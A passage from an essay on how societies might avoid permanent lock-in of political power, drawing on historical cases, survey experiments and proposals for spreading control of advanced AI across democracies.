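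The harms also fall unevenly. In El Salvador, most people feel safer under the state of exception, but it has also put innocent people in prison. A majority's consent to a risk means much less when it expects others to bear the harm than when it shares the risk.

#### Later generations

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if people could give away their own freedom, they could not give away their children's. Parents do make lasting decisions for their children, such as where to live and which debts the state takes on. Children can usually revise these as adults by moving away or voting for new policies, but they could not do so under lock-in.

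If the government had shaped later generations' preferences, their approval of the bargain would be weak evidence that it was good, because the same methods could have produced approval of almost anything. A critic could reply that every society shapes its children, and that people who grow up in successful democracies also learn to like democracy. The best answer is probably to give more weight to approval that lasts after people hear opposing views. The Beijing students' support for their government weakened after a few months of foreign news.

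MacAskill adds that moral progress may depend on new generations questioning the views of older ones. If parents or governments could choose what children value, societies might preserve their present mistakes along with their good ideas, even without a dictator.

#### Constitutions that limit voters

Some constitutions forbid majorities from abolishing democracy. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. Police had arrested many Communist members, and stormtroopers intimidated the remaining members of parliament. Germany's constitution of 1949 therefore bars any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, even if every member of parliament supports it.

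Such a rule is itself a small lock-in, because it binds people who never voted for it. Its defenders can reply that it protects later generations' ability to choose. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that an institution using AGI might resist every change except those that people endorse through processes such as democratic voting or moral reflection. In principle, the technology that could enforce a dictator's constitution could also protect free elections. But its designers would still have to decide what counted as a free election, and any mistake would be hard to correct.

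### What could make pluralism more durable?

#### Information about abuses

People may give up rights too easily because they don't think about how governments could misuse the powers they gain. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues tested this in *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic* (2023), using part of a survey that covered about 8,200 people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the spring of 2020, half of them read about strict measures in China and South Korea, such as forced quarantine and the publication of details about infected people. This half also read that these countries seemed to have contained the virus, and that groups such as Human Rights Watch feared lasting damage to civil liberties.

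| Answer | Average without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to sacrifice one's own rights, out of 10 | 6.5 | −0.14 |
| Lives per 100 expected deaths that tracking infected people must save | 51.1 | +3.6 |
| Lives per 100 expected deaths that tracking everyone must save | 57.4 | +2.8 |
| Willingness to suspend democratic procedures, out of 10 | 4.9 | No clear effect |
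| Wanted a link to a contact-tracing app | 36% | No clear effect |

The information made people more worried that governments would misuse their data, and slightly less willing to give up rights, especially privacy. It did not make them more supportive of democratic procedures. One reason may be that the text was about privacy and movement, and readers did not connect it with elections or parliament. The text also mixed a warning with evidence that strict measures worked, which could have persuaded some readers to accept them. A text about abuses alone might have had a larger effect.

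The Beijing experiment suggests that months of reading change people more than a single warning does. Information can protect a society only while independent journalists and courts can gather it, but people in the seven-country experiment gave up both for modest sums.

#### Income without political conditions

Conditional abundance is dangerous because people who refuse the conditions may have little to live on. A guaranteed income that no official could withdraw would let them refuse. Gustavo Bobonis, Paul Gertler and colleagues tested a small version of this in north-eastern Brazil, where politicians often win votes by doing favours for poor households. They helped build water tanks for randomly chosen households in drought-prone areas. Those households then asked politicians for fewer favours and were less likely to vote for the sitting mayor. A water tank provides far less than an income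 for life, but politicians couldn't take it back either.

Alaska has paid every eligible resident an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising larger payments, but legislators have continued to pay less than the old formula would require. Alaskans' dividends did not depend on how they voted, but they needed a vote to influence the amount, so a guaranteed income works better as a protection for elections than as a replacement for them.

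#### Expiry dates

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years, about the time it would take half of the adults alive at any moment to die. James Madison replied that regular lapses would weaken government and make property insecure. Modern legislatures use expiry dates more selectively, mostly for emergency powers.

Expiry dates on surveillance powers can work. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Key parts of that law were due to expire in 2015, so Congress had to vote on them again, and it ended the bulk collection. The expiry date helped because the public had learned about the abuse and Congress was free to refuse.

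An expiry date does little to limit emergency powers when the legislature obeys the government. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 was due to lapse after four years, but a parliament that contained only Nazis and their guests renewed it. El Salvador's legislature has likewise kept renewing its 30-day state of exception. A stronger rule would end emergency powers unless a large majority, including some of the opposition, voted to keep them, though it would still fail if the government could choose the opposition.

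#### Entrenched rights

Rules that ordinary majorities cannot change have a mixed record. India's Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that parliament could amend the constitution but not destroy its basic structure. In 1976, while Indira Gandhi's government ruled under emergency powers, the court let the government detain people without a hearing, and parliament passed an amendment that barred courts from reviewing constitutional changes. Voters removed Gandhi in 1977, and the court struck down the bar on review in 1980.

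El Salvador's constitution barred amendments to the principle that the presidency must change hands. In 2021 the legislature dismissed the country's top constitutional judges, and their replacements allowed President Bukele to run again. Entrenched rights seem to delay a government that still obeys judges, but they can't stop one that appoints new judges to reinterpret them.

Safeguards on AI systems can also be ineffective. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including cameras that read number plates and software that selects military targets. It found weak oversight in democracies as well as autocracies. In some cases, the people responsible for checking the AI's decisions did not follow the rules for doing so. The researchers chose controversial systems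 and relied on public information, so their findings don't show how common these failures are. But the findings suggest that a legal right to human review protects people only if someone makes sure the review happens.

#### Dividing control of AI

All these protections work only if nobody can override them by force. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, propose spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. A government that wanted to lock in its rule would then need the cooperation of others. But wider access to powerful AI could also help people who want to build weapons with it, and this danger could persuade voters to accept more control.

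No experiment can test the proposal before such AI exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after AGI will be possible only if governments work on them beforehand, while no government knows who will be ahead.
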